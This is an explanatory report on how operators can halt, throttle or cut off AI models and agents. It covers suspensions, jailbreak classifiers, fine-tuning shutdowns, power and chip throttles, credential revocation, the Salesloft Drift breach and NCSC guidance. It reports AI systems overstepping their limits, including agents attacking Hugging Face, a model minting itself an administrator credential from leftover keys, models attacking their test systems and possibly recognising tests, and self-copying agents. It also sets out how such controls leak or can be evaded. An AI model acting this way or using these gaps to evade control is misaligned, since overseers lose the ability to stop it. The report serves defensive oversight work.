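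Since then, politicians and companies have proposed explicit powers. According to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), a digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Anthropic proposed a federal bill in October that would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the developer's loss of control. On Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, the June order would not have met these conditions. Governor Gavin Newsom of California proposed broader powers in November. According to ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026), his plan would let state officials intervene when they judge that a company's models are at risk of going rogue, and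 would pursue "emergency brakes" for shutting down dangerous ones.

### Disabling one capability

Fable 5 came back with a narrower restriction. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, but Fable 5 otherwise works as before.

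Only an organization that runs the model can add such a filter, and a new one takes time to build and test. Anthropic had over two weeks for this one, while the suspension took effect in hours. A capability restriction is therefore a poor first response unless the filter already exists and the operator only has to make it stricter.

Anthropic also tries to limit how much harm a jailbreak can do before anyone responds. It sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a buffer around the dangerous ones, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter reaches mostly harmless material. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behavior at once. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic thinks someone eventually will. The filter would then do little to limit the harm, and the operator would probably have to suspend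 the model or block whole groups of users.

OpenAI restricted Astra's capabilities before releasing it in September 2026, so it did not have to build the restriction during an emergency. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general version will review code for security flaws and patch them, but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show a flaw can be used in an attack. OpenAI gave a small group of testers the more advanced functions first and planned to extend access through Daybreak.

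OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous cyber requests, added classifiers around it, and looks for misuse afterward. In the company's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one attempt in twelve for the classifiers and later checks to catch, and an attacker can try many times.

The layers also differ in how quickly an operator can change them. An operator can switch the outer filters on or off for one account almost immediately, but changing the trained refusals means training a different version of the model. The lower Daybreak tier, called Blue, removes the outer filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI says helps with everyday defensive work. But on the company's test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, the model completed only 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without it, and the refusals that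 remained came from training.

Such restrictions burden legitimate users in ways that are hard to predict. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might slow or stop work that has no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially during long agent runs. It expected the checks to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

### Closing fine-tuning services

The top Daybreak tier, Red, offers such a retrained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.6 Sol further on security work, partly so that it would refuse less, and it completes 95.0% of the same advanced requests. The result isn't evidence of how easily a customer could do this, because OpenAI did it deliberately and with its own expertise. But it shows that further training can substantially change which requests a model will complete, which is the main reason to close a fine-tuning service after signs of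 hostile use.

In a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples and the provider trains a variant of the model on them. The provider usually keeps the weights and runs the variant for the customer. Either the developer or a cloud company offering the service can close it. Rejecting new jobs takes effect immediately, but the provider has to cancel running jobs separately.

Closing a fine-tuning service doesn't disable the variants customers have already made, so a variant trained to stop refusing harmful requests remains as dangerous as before. The provider has to find the variants made from the affected model, work out which are harmful and disable those. Withdrawing the original model also stops variants that are small sets of changes loaded on top of its weights, but not those that are complete copies. OpenAI's search in July for every model related to the one that attacked Hugging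 Face shows how easily a developer can miss one, even among its own research models.

The provider can keep its external classifiers running on the fine-tuned variants while it searches. A customer's training doesn't remove these classifiers because they are separate from the model's weights, but a variant trained to answer in code or an unusual format might get past them. Withdrawing every variant at once is safer, but it also cuts off customers such as a clinic that trained the model on its own record format, and the original model may be a poor replacement. Neither step affects people who have their own copy of the weights.

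### Stopping downloads

The site hosting an openly available model has the most direct control over downloads. Either the site or whoever uploaded the model can remove its files or block downloads. The site can also require people to identify themselves and accept conditions before downloading, which amounts to an allowlist. Any of these changes can take effect within minutes.

Hugging Face disabled downloads of the model GPT-4chan in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had fine-tuned the openly available model GPT-J on posts from a 4chan message board known for hate speech, then used the resulting model to post there. People who had already downloaded GPT-4chan kept their copies and could share them elsewhere. GPT-J and a public collection of the posts also remained available, so a capable person could have made a similar model.

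Stopping downloads is most useful in the first hours after release, before many people have the files. If the model is popular, others may also have uploaded compressed or fine-tuned versions under different names, and the site has to find and remove each one. Removing a dangerous model late is unlikely to stop a determined attacker, but it can still stop people who wouldn't go looking for a copy.

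Downloaded models are harder to withdraw than hosted ones. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers in an evening because the model ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. If it had published the weights on June 9, the order of June 12 would not have removed the copies people had already saved.

### Hostile users and misaligned models

OpenAI distinguishes between the serious cyber harm that malicious people could cause with Astra and the harm the model could cause by taking unauthorized actions on its own. Access restrictions mainly address malicious use. A criminal needs an account, a permitted function, a service willing to retrain the model, or the model's files. Blocking each of these makes an attack slower and more expensive, even if some attackers get through.

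A model with concealed goals can act while working for an honest customer with a verified identity, whom the operator would have no reason to block. It can also act inside the developer's own systems, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Suspending every customer account would not have stopped those agents.

Disabling a capability helps more, but less than it appears to. Astra refuses to write exploits for the public, but the skill remains in its weights, and a model that refuses users might still use the skill for a purpose of its own. One OpenAI test gave models a nearly impossible hacking task and a chance to attack the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems 56% of the time when run without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra's ordinary behavior, but weaker evidence against concealment, since Astra may have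 recognized the test. OpenAI also runs monitors like its internal ones on customers' sessions, and these can stop Astra whoever the user is.

Allowlists can even increase this risk, because they give the most trusted customers the version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from misalignment as well as misuse. An honest security firm in Daybreak may still be running a model with few filters, strong hacking skills and access to sensitive code. If the developer suspects the model itself, trusting those customers is not a reason to leave them connected. It has to suspend the model for everyone, including its own staff and automated research, which is close to a full halt for that model.

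## Throttling inference and capping running instances

When weak evidence makes it hard to justify suspending a model for everyone, the operator can throttle it instead. Users keep their access, but the model does less work per hour. A dangerous activity that would have taken an afternoon might then take days, giving investigators time to find its cause. How much time they gain depends on how low the operator sets the limit and whether the activity can be split among many instances.

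### Where a limit can sit

The simplest limit is an hourly allowance of prompts for each account, with the server delaying or refusing any above it. This can affect agents much more than people. In the prompt-cap scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, agents had to stop several minutes into each hour until the company raised the cap. Restoring the lower cap makes agents impractical again but doesn't affect someone who asks a few questions a day. An attacker can avoid the cap by spreading the work over many accounts.

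Prompts are a crude measure of a model's work, because one prompt may ask for a single sentence and another may set an agent working all night. Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, are a better measure. A limit on tokens per second slows every step an instance takes.

An operator can also use the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to models, to take chips away from a model. This reduces the model's total output, no matter how many accounts the requests come from. Cloud providers can similarly restrict a customer's allocation of AI chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such access controls as already widely used.

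A cap on instances stops a server from starting new ones once a set number are running, but existing instances carry on. An outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had the same effect on ordinary computing in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), customers in one region could not start new virtual machines for hours, but machines already running stayed healthy. As with a blocked account, an AI operator would also have to end the dangerous instances already running.

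The outage also showed that blocking new starts can disrupt existing services. Amazon's database service Redshift automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. When it could not start replacements, some customers lost access to their databases.

Finally, an operator can restrict electricity, by lowering either the power each chip may draw or the total for a whole site.

### What a limit delays and what it bounds

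A rate limit sets how much work can be done per second or per hour. Work above the limit has to wait, but any amount can be finished given enough time. A ceiling sets a maximum that does not grow with time, such as 60 instances at once or 1,000 hours of computing for a task. A ceiling on computing hours limits the total computing a task can use, while a ceiling on instances limits only how many can act at the same time, so a job of fixed size is delayed but can still finish.

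Suppose a job takes 6,000 instance-hours, where one instance-hour is the work one instance does in an hour, and the work divides evenly among instances. With 1,200 instances the job takes 5 hours, and with a cap of 60 it takes 100. Under the cap, the job is 5% complete after 5 hours. If investigators need a full day to find the cause, it is 24% complete by then. With the cap, they have 95 more hours to stop the job, but it will still finish if they don't. A total budget of 1,000 instance-hours would end the job a sixth of the way through.

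The calculation fails for work that must happen in sequence. Imagine a break-in with 20 steps, each of which takes 15 minutes and depends on the result of the one before. A single instance can finish it in 5 hours, so reducing the ceiling from 1,200 instances to 60 makes no difference. Most large jobs mix both kinds of work. If S is the number of hours the sequential part takes, P the instance-hours of work that can be divided, and N the number of instances, the total time is

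T = S + P/N

The ceiling changes only the second term. To lengthen the first, the operator has to slow each instance. At a fifth of the normal token speed, the 5-hour break-in would take up to 25 hours. It would take less if the agent spends much of its time waiting for outside websites or programs, which an inference limit does not slow.

A small job can also finish under any cap that a business would tolerate. A job of 30 instance-hours takes half an hour on 60 instances. It would take 30 hours only if the whole service were cut to one instance. Throttling is therefore more useful against an attack on thousands of companies at once than against harm that a single answer can cause.

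### Systems that copy themselves

A computer worm spreads by copying itself to other machines, and an agent that can start new instances could multiply in a similar way. If every copy makes another in a fixed time d, the number after time t is

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/d)

If the number of copies of an AI doubles every hour, one copy becomes 1,024 in ten hours. At half speed, the number doubles every two hours, so there are only 32 copies after ten hours, but there are 1,024 after twenty and the number keeps growing. Throttling only delays this growth, while a cap of 60 instances stops it after about 6 hours at full speed or 12 hours at half speed. The cap works only if all the copies are on machines the operator controls, so it would not limit an escaped copy.

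The same reasoning applies to a cascade. If the systems run more slowly, fewer reactions happen before someone intervenes, though slowing them doesn't by itself end the loop.

A limit that combines a delay with a cut-off can stop a fast computer worm within a second. *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a program that limits a computer's outgoing connections. The computer can connect freely to the five machines it has contacted most recently. Requests to connect to other machines go into a queue, which the program releases at a rate of about one new machine per second. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the program blocks all further connections. Normal use rarely leaves more than a handful of requests waiting, but a fast worm fills the queue almost at once. In experiments with real worms, the program stopped Nimda in a quarter of a second,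 after letting out one connection.

The delay alone would have let the worm contact a new machine every second, but the hard limit on the queue stopped it. A similar rule for AI agents could first slow any agent that contacts unusually many new systems, then suspend it if its backlog keeps growing. An agent that stayed below the permitted rate would avoid both measures, as a slow enough worm would.

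The effect of throttling also depends on how many machines have it. Without throttles, the Nimda worm infected all 16 machines on the test network in just over 20 minutes. Throttling half of them made little difference to that time. With three-quarters throttled, the worm reached only about half the network in the same period and had still not infected every machine after 70 minutes. With all of them throttled, it could not spread. An AI company that caps its main service but not its research clusters or its partners' servers might likewise get a less than proportional benefit from the machines it caps.

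Williamson, writing about worms that spread through instant messaging, presents throttling as a way to slow and contain a virus until more definite remedies are ready. He concedes that throttling cannot stop a virus.

### Who bears the cost

The virus throttle barely affected ordinary users because a person's computer mostly returns to machines it has contacted before, while a worm keeps trying new ones. AI operators often can't use behavior to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, since a request to find flaws in a program can come from the program's owner or from a thief.

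Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests an hour, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and the operator cannot tell which. A uniform cap that admits 5% of requests lets through about 50 dangerous ones each hour and turns away more than 94,000 harmless ones. The dangerous share of admitted requests could also rise, because attackers can use software to resubmit refused requests while honest users give up.

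A uniform cap also works poorly against a faulty version, because it cuts good answers in the same proportion as bad ones. If the model is concealing its goals, a cap gives investigators time but doesn't help them identify which of its actions to examine. The developer can target limits more easily after a scope breach in a research cluster, because it knows which workloads are experiments and can slow them without affecting customers.

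An operator that can't separate dangerous requests from harmless ones can still decide which users throttling affects most. During its outage, AWS held back background tasks in Lambda, its service for running customers' code on demand, to leave capacity for requests whose senders were waiting for an immediate answer. Coskun (2025) describes a finer scale for AI workloads, developed to save electricity. The strictest tier allows no loss of performance, and the others allow average losses of up to 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours.

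These priorities rank jobs by how well they tolerate delay, not by how dangerous they are. A misbehaving agent that works for a hospital, or that can label its own job as urgent, might continue at full speed while harmless research stops. The operator therefore needs to protect the priority list from the agents it ranks, and has to draw it up before an emergency. In the scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, the company has to contact safety-critical customers who were not on its list and discuss moving them to other systems.

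### Cutting the power supply

Power limits have been tested in practice more than most other ways to slow AI, because electricity companies want data centers to use less power when the grid is short of it. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in London on 96 Nvidia chips that together drew 130 kilowatts. Software from the company Emerald AI lowered the chips' power limits and paused or delayed less important jobs. The trial took place over five days in December 2025 (Adshead, *National Grid, Nebius and Emerald hail datacentre power throttling*).

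When the grid operator sent a surprise emergency signal, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests it cut power by 40% in about a minute and held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. The most important jobs ran at nearly full speed throughout. According to Williams and colleagues, the system met every one of the more than 200 power targets it received.

This is good evidence that an operator can reduce an AI cluster's power quickly and repeatedly. It comes mainly from companies with an interest in the result, since most of the people who wrote the paper work for Emerald AI. Large AI sites also draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, hundreds of times as much as the test cluster. Other trials have been similarly modest. Construction Dive reports that a data center in Oregon cut its power use by 20% in simulated weather emergencies, and that a 96-megawatt site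 in Virginia, due in late 2026, is planned to test the method at scale. In March 2026, Reuters' *Stressed US grid forcing data centers to get more flexible* described such efforts as largely pilots. None of these trials involved containing a misbehaving model.

One of the successes reported by Williams and colleagues would count as leakage for that purpose. They limited the power of 80 chips in Ashburn, Virginia, while an identical cluster in Chicago ran the same model. Load-balancing software detected the slowdown in Ashburn and sent some of that site's requests to Chicago. Chicago's output rose by about as much as Ashburn's fell, and an automatic system there brought more chips into service. The average wait for the first token in Ashburn grew by only about 30 milliseconds. This is ideal for relieving a local grid, but limiting power at one site may barely slow the model as a whole. An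 operator who wants to throttle the model has to restrict every site that runs it, or stop the software from moving requests and adding chips.

### Why fewer watts may not mean fewer tokens

Even at a single site, a lower power limit may not slow the model. When a model writes its answer, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. It therefore draws much less power than its maximum, and a limit above its actual draw has no effect.

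Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, tested power limits on an Nvidia H200, a chip rated at 700 watts. For single requests, and for groups of up to 32 requests with short outputs, the chip drew less than 300 watts, and limits from 700 down to 280 watts changed the output speed by less than 3%. Power limits had a strong effect only when the chip produced long outputs for many requests at once, where a 280-watt limit reduced speed by up to 44%. Lowering the chip's clock speed by more than half usually slowed short outputs by about 1% or less.

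These exact figures may not carry over to large commercial models, because the tests used small models on one chip, with software settings that left the chip idle between operations. But *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found a similar pattern on newer Nvidia chips. A single reasoning request ran at about 48 tokens per second whether the power limit was 600, 500 or 400 watts. At 300 watts, it ran 3.1 times slower.

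An operator who lowers the power limit step by step might therefore see no effect at first and then a sudden, large slowdown. Power readings alone would not show how much the model had slowed, so the operator would have to measure tokens per second. Taking chips out of service gives more predictable control over total output, as long as nothing replaces them.

### Throttles inside the chip

Another weakness of software limits is that an AI system with enough access to the machine might remove them. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose building the limit into the chip, where no software can change it. The chip would restrict its own memory system when a trusted authority sent it a cryptographically signed command.

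The design treats the two stages of inference differently. The model processes the prompt during prefill, then writes the answer token by token during decode. Both stages use a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced decode performance by 80% but prefill performance by only 3%. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size reduced prefill performance by 80% and decode performance by 3%. An operator would probably need both restrictions to slow an agent in both stages.

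Because this method slows each instance, it would lengthen a chain of steps that an instance cap would not affect. It also acts on memory, so it can slow decode where a power limit would not. Six ordinary programs, for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing, generally slowed much less than the AI workloads, so an operator could in principle slow a model without making the chip useless for other customers.

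All these slowdowns come from a simulation of an older Nvidia chip, the A100. Ma and Forzani did not build a chip with the throttles, and they assume that an attacker cannot alter the hardware. They also leave open how the system would detect a dangerous model. If each chip ran at a fifth of its speed, a scheduler free to assign five times as many chips could restore the total output.

Other proposals would build a limit on total computation into the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes secure modules that count a chip's calculations and halt a training run before it exceeds an authorized total. This would limit how much computation a run can do, while slowing the chip only makes the run take longer. But developers could split a large run into smaller ones that each stay below the limit, and the modules are several years away. According to *Hardware-Level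 Governance of AI Compute*, enforced limits on the data passing between chips, meant to stop people from combining them into large clusters, do not exist yet either. New chips take years to design, and replacing those already in use takes even longer. In an emergency today, an operator would have to rely on account limits, the scheduler and the power supply.

### Lifting a limit

Removing a limit can itself cause an outage. OpenAI (2026) describes an incident on March 4, 2026, in which a circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models. During the pause, other automated systems kept adding changes to a queue, based on increasingly outdated information.

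When the circuit breaker was released, all the queued changes ran at once and took many of the servers that run the models out of service. Requests to several models slowed down or failed, with GPT-4o mini the worst affected of the major models. Engineers reassigned the capacity by hand, and service returned to normal about 30 minutes after the trouble began.

A safety throttle could fail in the same way, although the incident did not involve a dangerous model. Users, agents and automatic schedulers may all keep submitting work while the throttle is in force. OpenAI planned to make the state of its circuit breakers easier to see, to detect when its systems were acting on old information, and to prevent large batches of queued actions from running at once after a long pause.

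AWS lifted its limits more gradually in October 2025. Its engineers waited until requests for new virtual machines had stabilized, began to relax the limits at 11:23 a.m., and had everything running normally by 1:50 p.m. They eased the restrictions on Lambda the same way and cleared its backlog by 2:15 p.m. Amazon also planned to make one of its throttles adjust to the length of the queue.

After a safety incident, the operator has to inspect the backlog as well as release it slowly. The backlog may contain tasks that the misbehaving agents submitted before anyone identified those agents, and these tasks would start running as soon as capacity returned. The operator has to delete them and check whether the remaining tasks still make sense before raising the limit.

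## Revoking agents' tool, network and payment access

Revocation takes away an agent's permissions but leaves the model running. A throttled agent keeps all its permissions, so it can still read a customer's files or send money, only less often.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* warns that an agent with a valid credential may go ahead where a person would stop. An agent with access to the supplier database might change a supplier's bank details just to get an invoice through, which a clerk with the same access probably would not do.

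### Keys, tokens and sessions

The simplest credential is an API key, a long secret string that works until someone cancels it. Many online services also use access tokens, usually through a standard called OAuth. A user or administrator approves the connection once, and an issuing server then gives the agent a token that allows certain actions for a limited time, often about an hour. The agent may also get a refresh token, which lasts much longer and lets it get a new access token whenever the old one expires.

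Some systems check each access token with the issuing server, so a cancellation takes effect at the next request. Others check only the token's digital signature and expiry time, which is faster and works even if the server fails, but these systems accept a cancelled token until it expires.

| Credential | How long it usually works | What can survive its cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Until someone cancels it | Other keys the agent created with it |
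| Access token | Minutes to hours | The token itself until it expires, if the system checks only the signature |
| Refresh token | Days to months | Access tokens the agent has already obtained with it |
| SSH key, for logging in to servers | Until someone removes it from each server | Connections already open |
| Payment card | Until it expires or someone freezes it | Purchases the card company has already approved |

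Okta's *AI agent attack vector* notes that agents use keys and tokens that stay active across many sessions, without the forced logouts that limit a person's access. Okta sells identity software, so it has an interest in stressing this, but an agent set up in January could easily still have a working, forgotten key in June.

### A mass revocation, step by step

Suppose a company has 700 AI purchasing agents, and some of them start opening personnel files. The security team decides to revoke access for all 700 and then investigate why it happened.

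The team starts with a list of the agents and everything each one can log in to. It needs this list before the emergency, because compiling it from scattered settings could take days. The list should also include credentials the agents have found or created. In July, for example, an OpenAI model that had used leftover keys made itself an administrator credential, which might have kept working even if those keys had been cancelled.

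Next, the team stops the issuing server from giving these agents new tokens and cancels their refresh tokens. It then cancels their access tokens and API keys. If it canceled the access tokens first, an agent could use its refresh token to get a new one within seconds. It also helps to run all the cancellations from one script, at nearly the same time, because an agent that loses one login may try another.

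Many services check a credential only at login and then allow access for the rest of the session. Cancelling the credential may leave the session open, so the team has to end sessions separately, sometimes on each service's own administration page.

Blocking the agents' outgoing connections stops them from using credentials the team has failed to revoke. It also stops them from sending out data they have already collected. If all their traffic passes through a proxy, a server that relays requests, the team can block it with one rule.

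The team has to separately ask the bank or card company, which has its own credentials, to refuse new payments from the agents. Revoking the company's tokens doesn't cancel those credentials.

Finally, the team checks for actions the agents have already handed to other software, such as pending purchase orders and scheduled emails or program changes. That software uses its own credentials, so revoking the agents' access doesn't stop these actions. The team has to pause the software's queues and remove the agents' tasks.

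After the team revokes their access, the agents may still be running and retrying requests that now fail. Hundreds of agents retrying at once can overload a service, so the team should also stop the agents' harnesses once it has saved the logs.

### How many actions get through

The company's systems might check only signatures and expiry times. In that case, cancelling a 60-minute token does nothing until it runs out. If the agents got their tokens at different times, the tokens have between 0 and 60 minutes left, or 30 on average. At 10 actions a minute per agent, the number of actions after the revocation is about

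700 × 10 × 30 = 210,000

This leakage is heaviest at the beginning, when every token still works, and about three-quarters of the actions happen in the first half hour. If all the agents had renewed their tokens just before the revocation, the total would be 420,000 actions. If the team forgot to revoke the refresh tokens, the actions would not stop.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce the leakage proportionally. With 5-minute tokens, the average remaining time is two and a half minutes, and the agents complete about 17,500 actions. But the agents then request 8,400 new tokens an hour instead of 700, and they depend much more on the issuing server. If that server fails for 20 minutes, about a third of the agents lose access before it recovers when tokens last 60 minutes, but all of them lose access within the first five minutes when tokens last 5 minutes.

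Checking every action with the issuing server would bring the leakage close to zero. But the server would have to answer 7,000 checks a minute, and all work would stop whenever it failed.

Alternatively, a proxy can hold the credentials and add them to the agents' requests, so the agents never see them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, suggests this approach, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The operator can then use the proxy to cut an agent off immediately, even if its token is valid for another hour, and the agent has no copy to use elsewhere. But the proxy becomes another server on which all the work depends, and a valuable target for attackers.

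### The Salesloft Drift revocation

The arithmetic above starts when the operator decides to revoke, but a case from August 2025 suggests that finding out what to revoke can take much longer. Salesloft makes Drift, an AI chatbot for corporate websites. Customers had connected Drift to other services, including their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales and support records.

*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, reports that attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025, and stole the OAuth tokens that linked Drift to these services. *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) adds that they took refresh tokens. Short-lived access tokens would therefore have been little protection, since a thief with a working refresh token can keep getting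 new access tokens.

Google's investigators dated the theft of Salesforce data from August 8 to at least August 18. The theft affected up to 700 Salesloft customers, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*. Sources differ by a day on when Salesloft detected the breach. Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) says Salesloft confirmed the breach on August 19 and apparently revoked all connections between Drift and Salesforce on August 20. But Krebs on Security (2025) quotes an August 20 notice in which Salesloft said it had detected the breach that day.

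On either account, the revocation came within about a day of Salesloft learning of the breach, but 12 days after the theft began and two days after the last theft that Google initially reported. It may have prevented further thefts, but there is no evidence that it interrupted one.

The August 20 notice covered only the Salesforce connection. It asked customers to re-authenticate, which would invalidate the old tokens, but according to Krebs on Security it did not mention that the tokens had been stolen. A customer who read it as routine maintenance had little reason to hurry or to check for stolen data. Google publicly warned of the thefts on August 26.

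The attackers had also used tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, on August 9. According to The Stack's *Google says Salesloft Drift compromised Workspace accounts* (2025), Google confirmed this only on August 28, 19 days later and eight days after the Salesforce revocation. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* says the attackers had accessed a small number of mailboxes. Google revoked the tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace email.

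Revoking all of Drift's tokens would still have left the attackers with other credentials. They had searched the Salesforce records for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data service Snowflake, all of which keep working after Drift loses its access. Wiz therefore advised customers to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift, which left each customer with its own work to do after the revocation. Customers also lost the use of Drift for a time, because Salesforce removed it from its app store.

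The attackers in the Drift case were people with stolen tokens, so the case doesn't show how quickly a company could detect and cut off its own agents. A company that monitors its agents should notice misuse sooner than Salesloft did. The case still supports the view of Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the NCSC, who said after the AI incidents of summer 2026 that relying on detection "after the fact" would not be enough.

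### Cutting access at the model or at the resource

Salesloft, Salesforce and Google all cut access at the resource, meaning the system that holds the data or carries out the action. An operator can also cut an agent off from its model. If the model's developer stops answering an agent's requests, the agent can't decide on a next step, so its credentials go unused. One change can stop every agent that relies on the model, without a list of their tools.

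This fails if the harness can switch to a different model. The harness keeps the instructions, the record of what the agent has done and often the credentials. When one company's model stops responding, many harnesses can send the same record to another company's model, or to an open model on the user's own machine. The new model then continues the task with the same logins. Businesses set this up so that an outage at one AI company doesn't interrupt their work. Notion's switch to Opus 4.8 in June was similar, although it stayed with Anthropic's models. Switching may remove the danger if the first model caused it, but not if a malicious document or a person did.

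Criminals already use agent frameworks that don't depend on one AI developer. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes frameworks, originally for legitimate security testing, that attackers often combine with open models or with model access from illegal resellers. The security firm Infrawatch has found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines. Because no single AI company could switch them off, the NCSC's advice of November 24, 2026 is for the organizations under attack. It recommends limiting the requests that each account, token and session can make, and planting fake credentials that no honest user would touch, as an early warning.

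If the operator controls the machine where the harness runs, it can stop the harness directly. If someone else runs the harness, the only way to stop the agent regardless of which model it uses is to revoke its access at the resource. A database owner who cancels an agent's key protects only that database, so dozens of owners may have to act separately to stop a widely connected agent.

### Payments already sent

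Payments are the clearest case of an action that continues without the agent. Suppose that at 2:00 p.m. an agent instructs its bank to pay $40,000, and at 2:01 the operator stops the agent. Revoking the agent's token now would prevent only later payments. The bank already has a valid instruction, so it checks the balance and moves the money.

The operator's chance of stopping the $40,000 depends on the type of payment. A bank can usually cancel a payment scheduled for a later day if the customer asks in time. An instant transfer may arrive within seconds, and getting it back generally requires a fraud claim or the recipient's cooperation. A shop usually gets approval for a card purchase first and collects the money later, so purchases approved before a freeze may still go through. Sellers can also keep charging the company for subscriptions the agent has taken out.

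For fast payments, a spending limit set in advance is more reliable than a freeze, because it caps the loss before anyone notices a problem. If each of the 700 agents has a card with a daily limit of $500, together they can't spend more than $350,000 a day. The limit should apply to each agent's own card or account. If the agents pay from the company's main account, freezing that account may also stop wages and supplier payments.

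If an operator stops an agent after it sends a payment but before it records the payment, the agent may pay the same invoice again when restarted. Payment services can prevent this by giving each instruction a unique reference and ignoring duplicates, but only if the harness saved the reference before the agent stopped.

### The NCSC guidance

The NCSC published its advice on autonomous agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorized. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

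The NCSC guidance begins with how much autonomy an agent needs. A person may approve each action beforehand, watch and step in when necessary, or not be involved at all. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, considers this the best part of the guidance, because an agent that acts more freely needs stronger controls elsewhere.

Several of the recommendations would make mass revocation easier. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of people and other systems, and only the permissions its task requires. Its credentials should have the shortest workable lifetime. The NCSC counts API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the range of things it could damage, and the same list is a reasonable checklist of what to revoke.

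Network access should be off by default, with a list of permitted connections. If a list is too rigid for the task, a proxy can hold unusual connections until a person approves them. The NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside network, with the model hosted locally. At the strictest level, cutting the outside network can't separate the agent from its model, so the operator also needs a way to cut the local link between them.

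The NCSC wants organizations to be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately. According to Turner, it warns that ending an agent's process may not be enough to stop it, and calls for controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and their models. Named people should be responsible for each agent's activity, and investigators should have logs that nobody can alter. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to intervene.

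A further recommendation is to make agents easy for third parties to trace, for example by including identifying information in their outgoing messages. A website that notices strange requests could then warn the agent's owner or block only that agent.

The August advice follows guidance from May, which ASD's ACSC in Australia wrote with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organizations to consider lower-risk ways of handling repetitive tasks, which would leave fewer agents whose access might need revoking. The blogger jcmunera, discussing the guidance, argues that containing a compromised agent depends on revoking its identity instantly in every system it can log in to, rather than waiting for the next scheduled change of credentials.

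The NCSC's guidance is advisory and carries no penalty for companies that ignore it. The NCSC also doesn't specify how many minutes "immediately" allows, so two organizations could both claim to follow the guidance but have very different amounts of leakage.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

In the United States, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed national standards for controlling agents in the Stop Rogue AI Act. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) gives September 3 as the expected date of introduction, but *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Gottheimer's office, 2026) gives September 9.

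The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on finding, verifying and controlling agents. Organizations would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of every agent on their systems. They would verify who built and operates each one without relying on the vendor's word, and monitor agents for data theft and for behavior outside their approved limits. They would also be able to allow, deny or revoke an agent's access and actions at any time. Axios adds that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do.

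NIST would have a year after the bill became law to produce the standards. Most organizations could choose whether to follow them, and a private company with no federal contracts would have no new duty to revoke an agent's access. The main pressure to adopt the standards would come from government purchasing, because the bill would have federal agencies and their contractors build the safeguards into the agents they buy and use. Axios noted that other AI bills had made little progress in that session of Congress.

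The bill's supporters include the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, and GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names. Infoblox welcomed the bill's support for agent discovery built on the domain name system, the internet's address directory, which is Infoblox's line of business. These companies may gain from the standards, though that doesn't make the standards a bad idea.

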